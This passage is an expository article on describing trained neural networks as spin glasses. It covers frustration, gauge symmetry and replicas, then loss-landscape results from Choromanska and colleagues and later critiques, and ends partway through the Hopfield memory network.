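# Spin-glass descriptions of trained neural networks: energy landscapes, gauge symmetries and repeated frustration searches

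## Spin glasses, frustration and gauge transformations

A spin glass is a magnetic material in which the atoms' magnetic moments, or spins, interact in conflicting ways, so that no arrangement of the spins satisfies every interaction at once. Physicists first observed this behaviour in metals such as copper containing a little manganese. The force between two manganese spins alternates in sign as the distance between them grows. Because the manganese atoms sit at random places, the force pushes some pairs to point the same way and others to point opposite ways, in no regular order. Below a certain temperature the spins freeze into directions that form no repeating pattern. *Theory of spin glasses* (Edwards and Anderson, 1975) proposed an explanation of this freezing that set off decades of theoretical work, and methods from that work have since spread to optimisation, biology and machine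 learning.

A trained neural network also consists of many simple units joined by positive and negative connections of irregular strength. Researchers have described such networks as spin glasses in two ways, both using the same few ideas from magnetism. In one, the connection strengths are the variables and the network's error on its training data is the energy. In the other, the connection strengths stay fixed after training, and the variables are imaginary spins placed on the network's units.

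### The energy and the two standard models

In the simplest models each spin s_i takes only the values +1 and −1. Physicists call these Ising spins. A number J_ij, the coupling, says how strongly spins i and j favour agreeing (if it is positive) or disagreeing (if it is negative). The energy of an arrangement is

E = −Σ J_ij s_i s_j

where the sum counts each coupled pair once. A coupling is satisfied when J_ij s_i s_j is positive, because that term then lowers the energy. If every coupling is positive, the material is an ordinary ferromagnet, and its energy is lowest when all the spins agree.

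The Edwards-Anderson model places the spins on a regular lattice and couples only nearest neighbours, with couplings of random sign. The 1975 paper used spins that could point in any direction, but the two-valued version is the relevant one here. The Sherrington-Kirkpatrick model drops the lattice and couples every pair. In Zecchina and Perrupato's *From Spin Glass Theory to Optimization in High Dimensions* (2026), each coupling J_ij is an independent Gaussian random number with mean zero and variance 1/N, where N is the number of spins. With this scaling, the pull on a single spin is a sum of N − 1 random terms, each of variance 1/N, so its variance stays at about 1 however large the system grows, and the lowest energy grows in proportion to N.

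In both models the couplings are random but "quenched", meaning that they stay fixed while the spins change. Parisi illustrates this in *Gauge Theories, Spin Glasses and Real Glasses* with an imaginary alloy. Magnetic atoms occupy the sites of a lattice, and two kinds of non-magnetic atom, A and B, occupy the links between them at random. An A atom makes the coupling across its link positive, and a B atom makes it negative. The alloy solidifies at a temperature far above the one at which magnetic forces matter, so the spins do not affect where the A and B atoms settle. After that the A and B atoms cannot move, though the spins still flip.

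At temperature T, an arrangement of the spins with energy E has probability proportional to exp(−E/T), in units where Boltzmann's constant is 1. Hohm (2026) shows in *Lecture Notes on Statistical Physics and Neural Networks* that every arrangement is equally likely at very high temperature, and that as the temperature falls to zero, all the probability concentrates on the arrangements of lowest energy.

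### Frustration on a triangle

Sherrington's *Spin Glasses* names two ingredients of a spin glass, quenched disorder and frustration, so random couplings alone are not enough. Three spins can show frustration. Suppose the coupling is +1 between spins 1 and 2, +1 between spins 2 and 3, and −1 between spins 1 and 3. The spins have eight possible arrangements, but flipping all three leaves every product s_i s_j, and therefore the energy, unchanged. The arrangements form four such pairs, so we need to list only one from each.

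| Spins 1, 2, 3 | Coupling 1–2 (+1) | Coupling 2–3 (+1) | Coupling 1–3 (−1) | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| + + + | satisfied | satisfied | unsatisfied | −1 |
| + + − | satisfied | unsatisfied | satisfied | −1 |
| − + + | unsatisfied | satisfied | satisfied | −1 |
| + − + | unsatisfied | unsatisfied | unsatisfied | +3 |

None of the eight arrangements satisfies all three couplings. Six leave only one unsatisfied, and these have the lowest energy, −1. If all three couplings were positive, two arrangements would have an energy of −3 and the other six would have +1. The single negative coupling raises the lowest energy and triples the number of arrangements that reach it.

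The same thing happens on any closed loop. In the product of the quantities J_ij s_i s_j around the loop, each spin appears twice and cancels, leaving the product of the couplings. If every coupling is satisfied, this product is positive. A loop with an odd number of negative couplings has a negative product, so at least one coupling must stay unsatisfied however the spins are set. Such a loop is called frustrated, while a loop with an even number of negative couplings is not. Hohm gives the example of a square of four spins with couplings of strength 1, where the lowest energy is −4 if the four signs multiply to +1 and −2 if they multiply to −1.

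The physicist Gérard Toulouse put forward this picture in 1977. In *Ground-state correlations in the two-dimensional Ising frustration model*, Vannimenus, Maillard and de Sèze (1979) credit him with pointing out that couplings with random signs on a lattice give the simplest model with the competition essential to spin glasses. Other kinds of disorder do not produce this competition. In a letter titled *Spin Glasses and Roughening Transition*, Toulouse, Vannimenus and Maillard (1977) contrast frustration with cutting couplings at random, which makes a ferromagnet irregular but does not force any coupling to go unsatisfied.

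### The gauge transformation

The number of negative couplings in a magnet depends on which of each spin's two directions is labelled +1. That choice is arbitrary, so the count does not measure the magnet's disorder. For example, swapping the labels on spin 3 of the triangle changes the signs of that spin's couplings but leaves the magnet itself unchanged.

A gauge transformation is such a relabelling. Choose a number t_i, either +1 or −1, for every spin, and replace

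s_i by t_i s_i, and J_ij by t_i t_j J_ij.

If t_i is −1, spin i flips and every coupling attached to it changes sign. A coupling between two flipped spins changes sign twice, so it stays the same. Each term of the energy becomes t_i t_j J_ij × t_i s_i × t_j s_j, which equals the original term because t_i² and t_j² are both 1. The energy therefore does not change.

Setting t_3 = −1 on the triangle and leaving the other two at +1 keeps the coupling 1–2 at +1, changes the coupling 2–3 from +1 to −1, and changes the coupling 1–3 from −1 to +1. The arrangement + + + becomes + + −. Its energy in the new triangle is −(1 + 1 − 1) = −1, as before, and the unsatisfied coupling is still the one between spins 1 and 3. The negative coupling is now on a different side, but the product round the loop is still −1. Flipping spin 2 of the original triangle instead makes all three couplings negative, so a triangle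 with one negative coupling and a triangle with three differ only in how the spin directions are labelled.

A loop of any length keeps its sign for the same reason. A spin on a simple loop touches exactly two of the loop's couplings, so flipping it reverses two signs and leaves the loop's product unchanged. Conversely, if two sets of couplings agree in strength and in the sign of every closed loop, some gauge transformation turns one set into the other. *Duality relation for frustrated spin models* constructs this transformation by starting at any spin with t = +1, moving along a coupling, and choosing the next t so that the transformed coupling matches the one in the second set. When the walk closes a loop, the last coupling already matches because the loop signs agree.

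The possible sets of couplings therefore sort into classes, one for each pattern of loop signs. Nishimori (2026), in *Physical interpretation of spin-glass models with correlated disorder*, counts the sets in each class for couplings of ±1 on a connected lattice of N spins. There are 2^N choices of the t_i, and flipping all of them gives the same set, so each class contains 2^(N−1) sets. The triangle has two classes of four sets each. The signs multiply to +1 in the class without frustration and to −1 in the class with it.

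So frustration depends on the signs of loops and can't be inferred from the sign of a single coupling. Vannimenus and colleagues could study their lattices by hand partly because the ground-state energy and many other properties depend only on which loops are frustrated. The magnetisation (the average of the spins) is an exception, because relabelling spins changes it. *Frustration and ground-state degeneracy in spin glasses* recasts the lattice model to bring out Toulouse's suggestion that a broken "lattice gauge symmetry" explains the odd properties of these materials. The term "gauge" comes from particle physics, and Parisi shows that the lattice spin glass is literally a simple gauge theory, in which the couplings correspond to the force field and the spins to matter.

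The gauge symmetry has two limits. An external magnetic field adds a term −h s_i for each spin, which changes sign when the spin flips, so the energy is no longer invariant if the field is held constant. A gauge transformation also generally changes the couplings, so it translates between two descriptions and does not imply that one fixed set of couplings has many equivalent spin arrangements. When the couplings of a connected system are held fixed, it guarantees only that each arrangement is equivalent to the one with every spin flipped.

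### Disorder in disguise

The Mattis model shows that couplings can look random without being frustrated. It assigns each spin i a random sign ξ_i and sets J_ij = ξ_i ξ_j. With the pattern +, −, −, + on four spins, the couplings 1–2, 1–3, 2–4 and 3–4 are negative, while 1–4 and 2–3 are positive. These signs would look random to someone who did not know the pattern, but the product of the couplings around every loop is positive because each ξ_i on the loop appears twice.

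The couplings in the Mattis model have random-looking signs, but these are compatible with perfect order because the gauge transformation t_i = ξ_i turns every coupling into +1. Nishimori therefore calls the model "a ferromagnet in disguise". *Pattern Expansion of Spin Glasses* (Shen, Nussinov and Liu, 2026) likewise notes that the model's lowest-energy arrangement is the pattern ξ itself and that its energy landscape is equivalent to a ferromagnet's.

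Nishimori's main subject is a model that misleads the other way. The recipe has three steps:

1. Draw every coupling as +1 or −1 by a fair coin.
2. Draw one spin arrangement from those the magnet takes up at some chosen temperature.
3. Apply the gauge transformation that turns this arrangement into "all spins up".

After the third step, each coupling is +1 if the chosen arrangement satisfied it and −1 otherwise. At low temperature the arrangement satisfies most couplings, so most of the new couplings are positive and the system resembles a slightly disordered ferromagnet. But a gauge transformation doesn't change the sign of the product of couplings around any loop, so the frustration is exactly the same as in the original couplings, which were chosen by coin toss.

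A system is structurally balanced if some gauge transformation makes every coupling non-negative, as in the Mattis model. The term comes from the study of networks with positive and negative links. *Computing frustration and near-monotonicity in deep neural networks* (Wendin, Larsson and Altafini, 2025) gives an equivalent definition from that field, that the nodes can be divided into two camps with no negative links within a camp and no positive links between the camps. Most systems are not fully balanced, and the frustration index, ε, measures how far they are from balance as the smallest share of total coupling strength that must remain unsatisfied.

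### Minima, replicas and overlaps

A ground state is a spin arrangement with the lowest possible energy. Ground states come at least in mirror-image pairs, and frustration can multiply them, as the six on the triangle show. These states can still have much in common. In lattices of 18 × 18 spins with half the couplings negative, Vannimenus and colleagues looked for groups of spins that kept the same relative orientation in all the ground states. The largest such group typically contained more than half the spins.

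A local minimum is an arrangement whose energy no single spin flip lowers. Flipping spin i changes the energy by 2 s_i h_i, where h_i = Σ_j J_ij s_j is the total pull of the other spins on it, so an arrangement is a local minimum when no spin points against its pull. Every ground state is a local minimum, but so are many arrangements of higher energy, and Parisi notes that at low temperature a magnet can stay trapped in one of them for a very long time. Such traps can occur without frustration. Suppose the left half of a ferromagnet on a square lattice points up and the right half points down. Each spin along the straight boundary has one neighbour pointing the opposite way and at least two pointing the same way, so no single flip lowers the energy, although it is well above the minimum. By the gauge argument, a Mattis model on the same lattice has the same trap, but its random signs make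 the trap hard to see.

A replica is one of several copies of a system with identical couplings but independently chosen spins. The overlap of two replicas a and b is the average product of their matching spins,

q_ab = (1/N) Σ s_i^a s_i^b.

The overlap is 1 if the two arrangements are identical, near 0 if they are unrelated, and −1 if every spin in one is reversed in the other. Relabelling spin i flips it in both replicas, so a gauge transformation leaves the overlap unchanged, although it can change the magnetisation. The overlap can detect frozen order that has no visible pattern. Edwards and Anderson identified the spin-glass state by a closely related quantity, which measures whether a spin that points in some direction now still tends to point that way a long time later.

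Theorists introduced replicas to make a calculation easier. The thermodynamics of a magnet follows from ln Z, where Z is the sum of exp(−E/T) over all arrangements, and the theorist wants the average of ln Z over the random couplings. This average is hard to compute directly, but averaging a power Z^n is much easier because, for a whole number n, Z^n is the same sum for n replicas taken together. The identity ln Z = lim (Z^n − 1)/n, with n going to zero, connects the two. Once the average over couplings is done, the answer depends on the matrix of overlaps between replicas.

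Replica symmetry is the assumption that all pairs of distinct replicas have the same overlap. It is a natural assumption because nothing distinguishes one copy from another, but it fails in the Sherrington-Kirkpatrick model at low temperature. Sherrington recounts that it leads there to a negative entropy, which is impossible for spins with discrete values. Parisi found the correct solution, in which the overlaps take a range of values, and Zecchina and Perrupato note that rigorous proofs confirmed it years later.

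Physically, replica symmetry breaking means that replicas settle into many different states, so their overlaps take a spread of values. For a ferromagnet below its critical temperature, a histogram of overlaps has two sharp peaks, one for replicas magnetised the same way and one for replicas magnetised oppositely. For the Sherrington-Kirkpatrick model just below its critical temperature, leaving mirror images aside, Sherrington describes one peak for pairs in the same state and a continuous stretch from zero up to that peak for pairs in different states. Shen and colleagues say it is still debated whether lattice models in two or three dimensions behave this way, and they list several rival pictures.

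A quantity is self-averaging if its variation from one random draw of the couplings to another, relative to its mean, goes to zero as N grows, so that it takes nearly the same value in every large sample. Energy per spin is self-averaging, so two large pieces of the same alloy have the same bulk properties even though their atoms sit in different places. The distribution of overlaps is not self-averaging when replica symmetry breaks, so two samples can have the same energy per spin but different arrangements of low-energy states.

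### Feedforward networks and the two readings

The link between spins and neurons predates modern deep learning and goes back at least to the Hopfield network, a model of memory from the early 1980s. Each neuron in this network takes the value +1 or −1, and a symmetric weight connects each pair. At every step, one neuron switches to +1 if the weighted input from the others is positive and to −1 if it is not. Hohm shows that these steps lead to a local minimum of an energy function that has exactly the form of the spin-glass energy, with neurons in place of spins and weights in place of couplings. When the network stores several memories, its weights are a sum of Mattis couplings, one for each pattern.

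The networks in use today are mostly of another kind, and for them the analogy takes more work. A feedforward network passes numbers through a sequence of layers, always in one direction. If z_(k−1) is the list of numbers leaving one layer, the next layer computes

z_k = ReLU(W_k z_(k−1) + b_k).

The matrix W_k holds the weights, one for each connection between a neuron in the earlier layer and a neuron in the later one. The list b_k holds the biases, constants that shift each neuron's input. ReLU (rectified linear unit) replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The last layer usually omits it. Training starts from random weights and uses examples with known answers. The loss is a single number that measures how far the network's outputs are from those answers, and training changes the weights and biases in many small steps that tend to reduce it. No variable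 in this process flips between +1 and −1, and no neuron acts back on the neurons that feed it.

Researchers who want to describe a neural network as a spin glass must therefore decide what to treat as a spin. Wendin and colleagues use two-valued spins on the neurons. They distinguish this choice from earlier work that compares the loss to the energy of a spherical spin glass, a model whose spins are real numbers with a constraint on their total length. The two choices differ in how they map almost every part of the network to the spin glass.

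| | Weights as the moving parts | Neurons as the moving parts |
|---|---|---|
| Spins | the weights, as real numbers | a value +1 or −1 placed on each neuron |
| Quenched disorder | the training data | the trained weights |
| Energy | the training loss | −Σ J_ij s_i s_j, with the weights as couplings |
| Name of the landscape | loss landscape | spin energy landscape |

The right-hand column needs one adjustment, because a coupling between two spins acts in both directions and a weight acts only forward. Wendin and colleagues therefore treat the weights as undirected. This is unambiguous because a feedforward network has no directed cycles, so two neurons never have opposing connections that would have to be merged into one. The undirected network does have closed loops. In a plain stack of layers, the shortest loops join two neurons in one layer to two neurons in the next through four weights.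 Such a loop is frustrated, in the same sense as the triangle, if one or three of its weights are negative.

A low point in the loss landscape is a set of weights that performs well on the training data, whereas a low point in the spin energy landscape is an assignment of signs to the neurons of a network whose weights are fixed. The training data and the loss affect the spin energy only through the trained weights. The spins also differ from the neurons' activities, since ReLU outputs are never negative and change with the input. The spin energy has the full gauge symmetry, because flipping a neuron's spin along with the signs of all its weights leaves the energy unchanged. However, the network may not compute the same function after such a flip, since ReLU treats positive and negative inputs differently.

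## The view that the training loss is a spin-glass energy over the weights

Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce the loss, but it can get stuck in a local minimum of the loss landscape, a set of weights that no small change improves. In the late 1980s and early 1990s, engineers working with small networks found training unreliable. Researchers with larger networks later noticed that repeated runs performed very similarly, even though the landscape has many local minima. In 2016, Świrszcz, Czarnecki and Pascanu, in *Local minima in training of neural networks*, still called it a long-standing question why bad minima seem to do so little harm.

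In *The Loss Surfaces of Multilayer Networks* (2015), Choromanska, Henaff and colleagues argued that, under certain assumptions, the training loss of a large ReLU network is the energy of a spherical spin glass, with the weights as its spins and the data supplying its random couplings. This let them use an existing mathematical result that almost all minima of such a spin glass lie within a narrow range of energies. Later researchers mostly gave up on an exact mapping, but the argument is still the clearest case for treating weights as spins.

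### A network's output as a sum over paths

The derivation starts with exact algebra. Take a network with two inputs, x_1 and x_2, two hidden neurons and one output, and leave out the biases. The first hidden neuron receives a_1 x_1 + a_2 x_2. ReLU lets that sum through only if it is positive, and the output neuron then receives it multiplied by a further weight v_1. The second hidden neuron works the same way with weights b_1, b_2 and v_2. In total, the output neuron receives

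A_1 a_1 v_1 x_1 + A_1 a_2 v_1 x_2 + A_2 b_1 v_2 x_1 + A_2 b_2 v_2 x_2

where A_1 is 1 if the first hidden neuron is on and 0 if it is off, and A_2 does the same for the second. Each of the four terms belongs to one path from an input to the output. It is the product of the input where the path starts, the weights along the path and an on/off factor.

Deeper networks work the same way. Suppose there are H layers of weights, and so H − 1 hidden layers, with n_0 inputs, n_k neurons in layer k and a single output. A path picks one neuron in each layer, so there are Ψ = n_0 n_1 ⋯ n_H paths. The output is

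Y = q Σ x A w^(1) w^(2) ⋯ w^(H)

where the sum runs over all paths, A is 1 only if every neuron on the path is on, and q is a fixed scaling factor.

This way of writing the output is exact so far, and *Emergent weight morphologies in deep neural networks* (2025) still uses it. As long as no neuron switches on or off, the output is a polynomial of degree H in the weights. But changing a weight can switch neurons, so the full landscape consists of many polynomial pieces joined at their edges. The terms also share factors. In the small example, x_1 and v_1 each appear in two of the four terms.

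### The assumptions that turn the sum into a spin glass

In a spherical spin glass, every product of spins has its own independent random coupling. To get from the path sum to such an energy, Choromanska and colleagues assumed the following:

1. Every path has its own input, an independent Gaussian number with mean 0 and variance 1. In a real network, all the paths that start at one input share its value.
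2. Every path has the same probability ρ of being on.
3. Whether a path is on does not depend on the data. Averaging over the on/off factors then simply replaces each A by ρ.
4. The weights are highly redundant, so a network with far fewer distinct weight values would make nearly the same predictions.
5. These distinct values are spread evenly over the connections, so that every ordered product of H of them occurs about equally often.
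6. The squares of the distinct weights have a fixed average. This puts the weights on a sphere.
7. The loss is linear in the output. The authors treated two losses. For the absolute loss |Y_t − Y|, they set the correct answer Y_t to S or −S, where S is the largest output the network can produce, so the loss is always S − Y or S + Y. For the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − Y_t Y), they replaced the "max" by another random on/off factor, independent of the output.

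The sign in front of Y doesn't matter, because the Gaussian numbers are as likely to be positive as negative. Apart from constants, the loss is then

E(w) = Λ^(−(H−1)/2) Σ X_(i1 … iH) w_i1 w_i2 ⋯ w_iH, with Σ w_i² = Λ.

Each index runs from 1 to Λ, the number of distinct weights. Λ is set to the H-th root of Ψ, so that there are exactly as many products as paths.

Physicists call this energy the spherical p-spin model, where p is the number of spins multiplied together in each term. A path through H layers passes through H weights, so p = H. When H = 2, the spins interact in pairs, as in the Sherrington-Kirkpatrick model, except that here they are real numbers that together define a point on a sphere.

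Even for a small network, the assumptions change the model substantially. A network with 100 inputs, 25 hidden neurons and one output has 2,525 weights and 2,500 paths. In the matching spin glass, 50 spins (the square root of the number of paths) replace the weights, and 2,500 independent random couplings replace the 100 input values.

### The band of critical points

A critical point is a point where the gradient of the landscape is zero. Its index is the number of independent directions in which the landscape curves downhill from it. A local minimum has index 0, and a saddle point has index 1 or more. Antonio Auffinger, Gérard Ben Arous and Jiří Černý had calculated how many critical points of each index the spherical p-spin model has at each energy when Λ is large. Choromanska and colleagues applied these results to neural networks.

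The index depends on energy in a simple way. The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of the energy, and its negative eigenvalues correspond to the downhill directions. At a critical point with energy Λu, the Hessian of the spin glass is a random symmetric matrix plus a multiple of the identity that depends on u. Its eigenvalues form a semicircle-shaped distribution, centred at −Hu and reaching 2√(H(H−1)) to either side. Lowering the energy therefore slides the whole semicircle towards positive values. Its left edge reaches zero at u = −E_∞, where

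E_∞ = 2√((H−1)/H).

Critical points above this energy are almost certainly saddles of very high index, because the energy curves downward along a fixed fraction of all directions. Those below it have at most a few negative Hessian eigenvalues.

In a large system, critical points below the ground-state energy, −ΛE_0, are very unlikely. All the critical points of low index therefore lie in a band between −ΛE_0 and −ΛE_∞. A decreasing sequence E_1, E_2, …, which converges to E_∞, divides this band into layers. The lowest layer contains only local minima, the next also contains saddles of index 1, the one above that also contains saddles of index 2, and so on.

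The expected number of critical points below energy Λu grows like exp(ΛΘ(u)), where Θ is a known function that increases with u inside the band. So minima near the top of the band far outnumber those near the bottom. Minima also outnumber saddles within the band, and the number of local minima outside it shrinks exponentially as the network grows.

The formula for Θ gives the width of the band. For H = 3, E_0 is about 1.657 and E_∞ about 1.633. The average energy over the sphere is zero, so a minimum at the top of the band is 98.5% as deep as the global minimum. If training loss behaved like this, it would hardly matter which minimum a run ended in. Training would pass the high saddles, which have many downhill directions, and settle near the top of the band. Small networks could still end in poor minima, because the result becomes precise only when Λ is large.

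The guarantee weakens as the network gets deeper, though. For H = 20, the same formula gives an E_0 of about 2.34 and an E_∞ of about 1.95, so minima at the top of the band are only 83% as deep as the global minimum. At H = 2, the band has no width. The energy is quadratic, and its only minima are two opposite points, both global.

Finding the global minimum in this landscape would take exponentially long, because the search would have to cross barriers around other minima, and these barriers grow in proportion to Λ. Choromanska and colleagues thought finding it would also be pointless, because the global minimum often overfits the training data.

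These results describe how many critical points exist at each value of the loss. They don't follow a training run, and the paper only conjectures that stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard training method, ends up in the band.

### Training networks from many random starts

To check whether real networks behave this way, Choromanska and colleagues shrank the images in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, to 10 × 10 pixels. They trained 1,000 networks with one hidden layer, using widths of 25, 50, 100, 250 and 500 neurons. Each run started from different random weights and lasted 200 passes through the data. For comparison, they ran gradient descent on spin glasses of several sizes, from 25 to 500 spins, with 1,000 random starting points for each size.

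The average loss changes with width, so the losses were divided by a fitted curve before their spreads were compared. The test losses of the smaller networks varied widely, and some were high. Even after the rescaling, the spread narrowed as the networks grew. The spin glasses behaved similarly, with their final energies gathering around −E_∞.

This is good evidence that the choice of starting weights mattered less in wider networks on this task, but weaker evidence for the spin-glass explanation. A network with one hidden layer has H = 2, and the matching spin glass has a single pair of minima and no band, so results from such a network can't confirm the layered structure predicted for deeper ones. Self-averaging could also narrow the spread, however the minima are arranged.

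The theory describes training loss, but the histograms show test loss. The correlation between the two across runs fell as the networks grew, from 0.76 with 25 hidden neurons to 0.41 with 500. Choromanska and colleagues took this as further evidence that finding the lowest possible training loss is of little use.

They also measured the index of the solutions for networks with up to 100 hidden neurons, counting eigenvalues smaller than 0.001 in magnitude as zero. Every solution was either a minimum or a saddle with on the order of 1% negative eigenvalues. This rules out the worst saddles, but a network with 25 hidden neurons and 100 inputs has at least 2,500 weights, and 1% of those is about 25 downhill directions. In the theory, a low index means a number of downhill directions that stays fixed as the network grows, but at a constant percentage that number would increase.

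### Shared inputs and the deep linear network

Choromanska, LeCun and Ben Arous (2015), in *Open Problem*, a paper for that year's Conference on Learning Theory, described their assumptions as "possibly unrealistic" and asked whether anyone could drop some of them. According to Kawaguchi (2016), in *Deep Learning without Poor Local Minima*, they singled out the assumptions that every path has its own input and that a path's on/off state is independent of the data. *The Loss Surface of Residual Networks* (2016), which applied a similar analysis to networks with shortcuts between layers, also states that its assumptions do not hold.

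Kawaguchi pointed out that the reduction also discards the labels. The final energy doesn't depend on them, so it is the same for a network learning to recognise digits as for one fitting random labels. The reduction also removes the nonlinearity, leaving only the constant ρ.

Kawaguchi then kept only two of the assumptions, that all paths are equally likely to be on and that their states are independent of the data and the weights. Paths still share inputs and weights, as in a real network. Averaging over the on/off factors gives a deep linear network, which only multiplies its input by one weight matrix after another. Kawaguchi proved that, under mild conditions on the data, every local minimum of this network's squared loss is a global minimum. All other critical points are saddles, although some have no direction of downward curvature when the network has two or more hidden layers.

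Kawaguchi's argument and the spin-glass argument both imply that training will find good solutions, but they rely on incompatible landscapes. Kawaguchi's landscape has no poor minima, whereas the spin glass with H = 3 or more has exponentially many minima at different heights. The comparison is imperfect because Kawaguchi used a different loss and did not confine the weights to a sphere, but it suggests that much of the spin glass's ruggedness comes from giving each path its own random input, which real networks do not do.

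To support the redundancy assumption, Choromanska and colleagues trained a network whose weights could take only three values, and its accuracy fell by less than 2.5%. They also proved that if two networks rarely disagree in their predictions, the signs of their outputs are highly correlated. But critical points depend on how the loss changes when the weights move, and two networks can agree on nearly every prediction and still have different loss landscapes, especially if one has 2,525 weights to adjust and the other has 50. The spherical constraint on the weights seems less of a worry, since training often penalizes large weights, which has a similar effect.

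### A sparse network in place of independent paths

In *On the energy landscape of deep networks*, Chaudhari and Soatto (2015) tried to derive a spin-glass energy from the loss without assuming independent paths. Their network has p hidden layers of n neurons, and each neuron has on average only n^(1/p) nonzero weights, with random signs. Each neuron outputs 1 if its input passes a threshold and 0 otherwise. Paths still overlap, but Chaudhari and Soatto argue that the overlaps contribute little to the loss. The weights can take only about n different values, which serve as the spins. After one more approximation, which places the spins on a sphere, the share of wrong predictions has the same distribution as the energy of a spherical p-spin glass, up to a constant.

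The derivation therefore relies on sparsity instead of independence. This requires the weights to be drawn at random, which trained weights are not.

Chaudhari and Soatto also used the analogy to design a training method, AnnealSGD. It draws on a result by the physicist Yan Fyodorov about how a random magnetic field changes the number of critical points of a spherical spin glass. The number is exponential in n when the field is weak, grows only as a power of n in a narrow intermediate range, and falls to two, one minimum and one maximum, when the field is strong. AnnealSGD imitates the field by adding a push in a fixed random direction to every training step and gradually weakening it.

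The method reduced error slightly. On MNIST, a fully connected network with 16 hidden layers reached a validation error of 2.48%, against 2.92% without the push, averaged over ten runs. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, a convolutional network's test error fell from 8.42% to 7.95% over two runs. Drawing a new random direction at every step gave 8.16%, so keeping the direction fixed seems to matter, as the authors expected from the magnetic analogy. But they tuned the push's strength and decay rate by hand, so the experiments did not test the predicted threshold. For convolutional networks, they suggested using spin-glass analysis "at least as a loose source of inspiration".

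They also use the landscape's exponentially many minima to help explain why training is so sensitive to the initial weights, whereas Choromanska and colleagues used the same energy to explain why the starting point hardly matters in large networks. Because the model fits both observations, it needs sharper predictions before either can count as strong evidence for it.

### Removing the restriction to ReLU

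ReLU is one of many activation functions, the rules that turn a neuron's input into its output. Baskerville, Keating and colleagues (2021), in *The loss surfaces of neural networks with general activation functions*, asked whether the mapping from training loss to spin-glass energy depends on ReLU. They expected to have to assume Gaussian data and independence, as is common in the analysis of complicated systems. A result that held only for ReLU would have worried them much more, because networks with other activation functions also train well.

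They approximated a general activation function by a chain of straight-line pieces, each with a slope and an intercept. Both pieces of ReLU pass through the origin, so their intercepts are zero. A nonzero intercept adds a constant to a neuron's output, and this constant passes through only the remaining layers. The energy therefore gains terms that are products of fewer than H weights, with fixed coefficients instead of random ones. The rest of the derivation follows the 2015 paper closely, including its assumptions about paths and redundancy.

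The extra terms are too weak to change the main result. The thresholds E_0, E_1 and so on stay the same, and so does Θ, the exponential growth rate of the total number of critical points. But Baskerville and colleagues lost the exact layering of the band, as this comparison of the possible indices shows.

| Energy divided by Λ | Choromanska and colleagues (ReLU) | Baskerville and colleagues (general activation) |
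|---|---|---|
| −E_0 to −E_1 | 0 | 0 to 2 |
| −E_1 to −E_2 | 0 or 1 | 0 to 3 |
| −E_2 to −E_3 | 0 to 2 | 0 to 4 |
| −E_3 to −E_4 | 0 to 3 | 0 to 5 |

The blurring comes from the method of proof, which could only bound the index. It doesn't mean that saddles of index 2 occur in the lowest layer. The activation function affects the count itself through a factor in front of the exponential.

Baskerville and colleagues thought this result both supported and weakened the case for the spin-glass description. It showed that the 2015 conclusions do not depend on ReLU, but also that the description barely changes with the activation function, even though that choice can make a large difference to training in practice.

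They also tested the on/off assumption, which they called "the weakest link" in both papers. If the on/off states were independent with a common probability, every neuron should be on for about the same fraction of inputs, and every input should switch on about the same fraction of neurons. They checked this in fully connected and convolutional networks, before and after training, using both MNIST digits and random noise.

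For ReLU networks, the second prediction mostly held, since the fraction of active neurons varied little from input to input, except when a fully connected network trained on digits received noise. The first prediction mostly failed. Neurons differed widely in how often they were active, and only an untrained fully connected network given noise came close to a common rate. Even a perfect match would not have shown that the neurons were independent, because neurons with equal rates can still switch on and off together. The assumption is therefore most plausible before training, but the explanation is meant to apply to the minima that training reaches.

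### From an exact mapping to random-matrix statistics

The derivation of the band also depends on the Hessian's eigenvalues forming a semicircle that shifts with energy, which produces the band's layers. Baskerville and colleagues cite measurements from 2018 to 2020 showing that the Hessians of real deep networks instead have a few very large eigenvalues and a great many close to zero. Choromanska and colleagues had themselves noted that the minima of large networks have many eigenvalues near zero. Without the semicircle, the derivation no longer applies. Baskerville and colleagues also doubt that average counts of critical points are very informative about algorithms that run for a realistic time, and they cite studies of training dynamics that support this doubt.

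Later work therefore relies less on the spin-glass analogy. Baskerville's doctoral thesis, *Random matrix theory and the loss surfaces of neural networks* (2023), first extends the spin-glass models to more kinds of network, but its later chapters study the gaps between neighbouring eigenvalues. These gaps follow the same statistical law in many kinds of large random matrix, even when the overall eigenvalue distributions are very different. Baskerville found this law in the Hessians of real networks, then assumed it to calculate other properties of the loss landscape. This approach doesn't require independent paths or a spherical constraint on the weights. But because so many different matrices obey the law, finding it in a network's Hessian can't show that the network is a spin glass.

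Other researchers have applied spin-glass methods to simpler networks. *Exploring Loss Landscapes through the Lens of Spin Glass Theory* (2024) considers only ReLU networks with one hidden layer. In *Statistical Physics Methods for Non-Convex Neural Network Models*, Annesi (2025) used the replica method to study the negative perceptron, a model with a single layer of weights. In such a model, the weights are the variables and the data are the quenched disorder, so the correspondence with a spin glass doesn't require a chain of assumptions. Annesi found that the solutions form a star-shaped set, in which straight lines within the set connect at least one central solution to all the others. This differs greatly from a landscape of isolated minima separated by high barriers.

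## The view that trained weights are frozen disorder acting on neurons

The other reading places a spin on each neuron of a trained network and treats the network's weights as couplings between the spins. Because the weights enter the energy formula at their trained values, this reading does not need the assumptions about independent paths that turn a training loss into a spherical spin glass. Its weakness is that the neurons of a feedforward network are not spins, so the reading needs an argument connecting the spins' energy to what the network does.

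The idea comes from a type of network for which no such argument is necessary.

### Hopfield's memory network

*Neural networks and physical systems with emergent collective computational abilities* (Hopfield, 1982) described the recall of a memory as the movement of a physical system. The network starts in a state that resembles a stored pattern, perhaps with some entries wrong, and moves towards that pattern. According to *Hopfield models as generalized random mean field models*, Pastur and Figotin had already introduced the same model as a simple spin glass, and Hopfield arrived at it independently.

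To store p patterns, each a list of N random signs, the network uses the couplings

J_ij = (1/N) Σ ξ_i ξ_j

where the sum runs over the patterns and ξ_i is the sign that a pattern gives to neuron i. Each term is a Mattis coupling, so one stored pattern causes no frustration. Neither do two, because the gauge transformation that straightens out one of them leaves every coupling at either 0 or 2/N. With three or more random patterns, some loops are generally frustrated whatever the labelling.

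A rough calculation shows how the patterns interfere. Suppose a network of N neurons stores p patterns and is in the state of one of them. That pattern's own term pulls each neuron towards its correct value with strength 1. The other patterns add random noise with a standard deviation of about √(p/N). A neuron flips only if the noise opposes this pull and exceeds 1, which is rare when p is much smaller than N. But each wrong neuron slightly weakens the correct pull on all the others, which can cause more errors.

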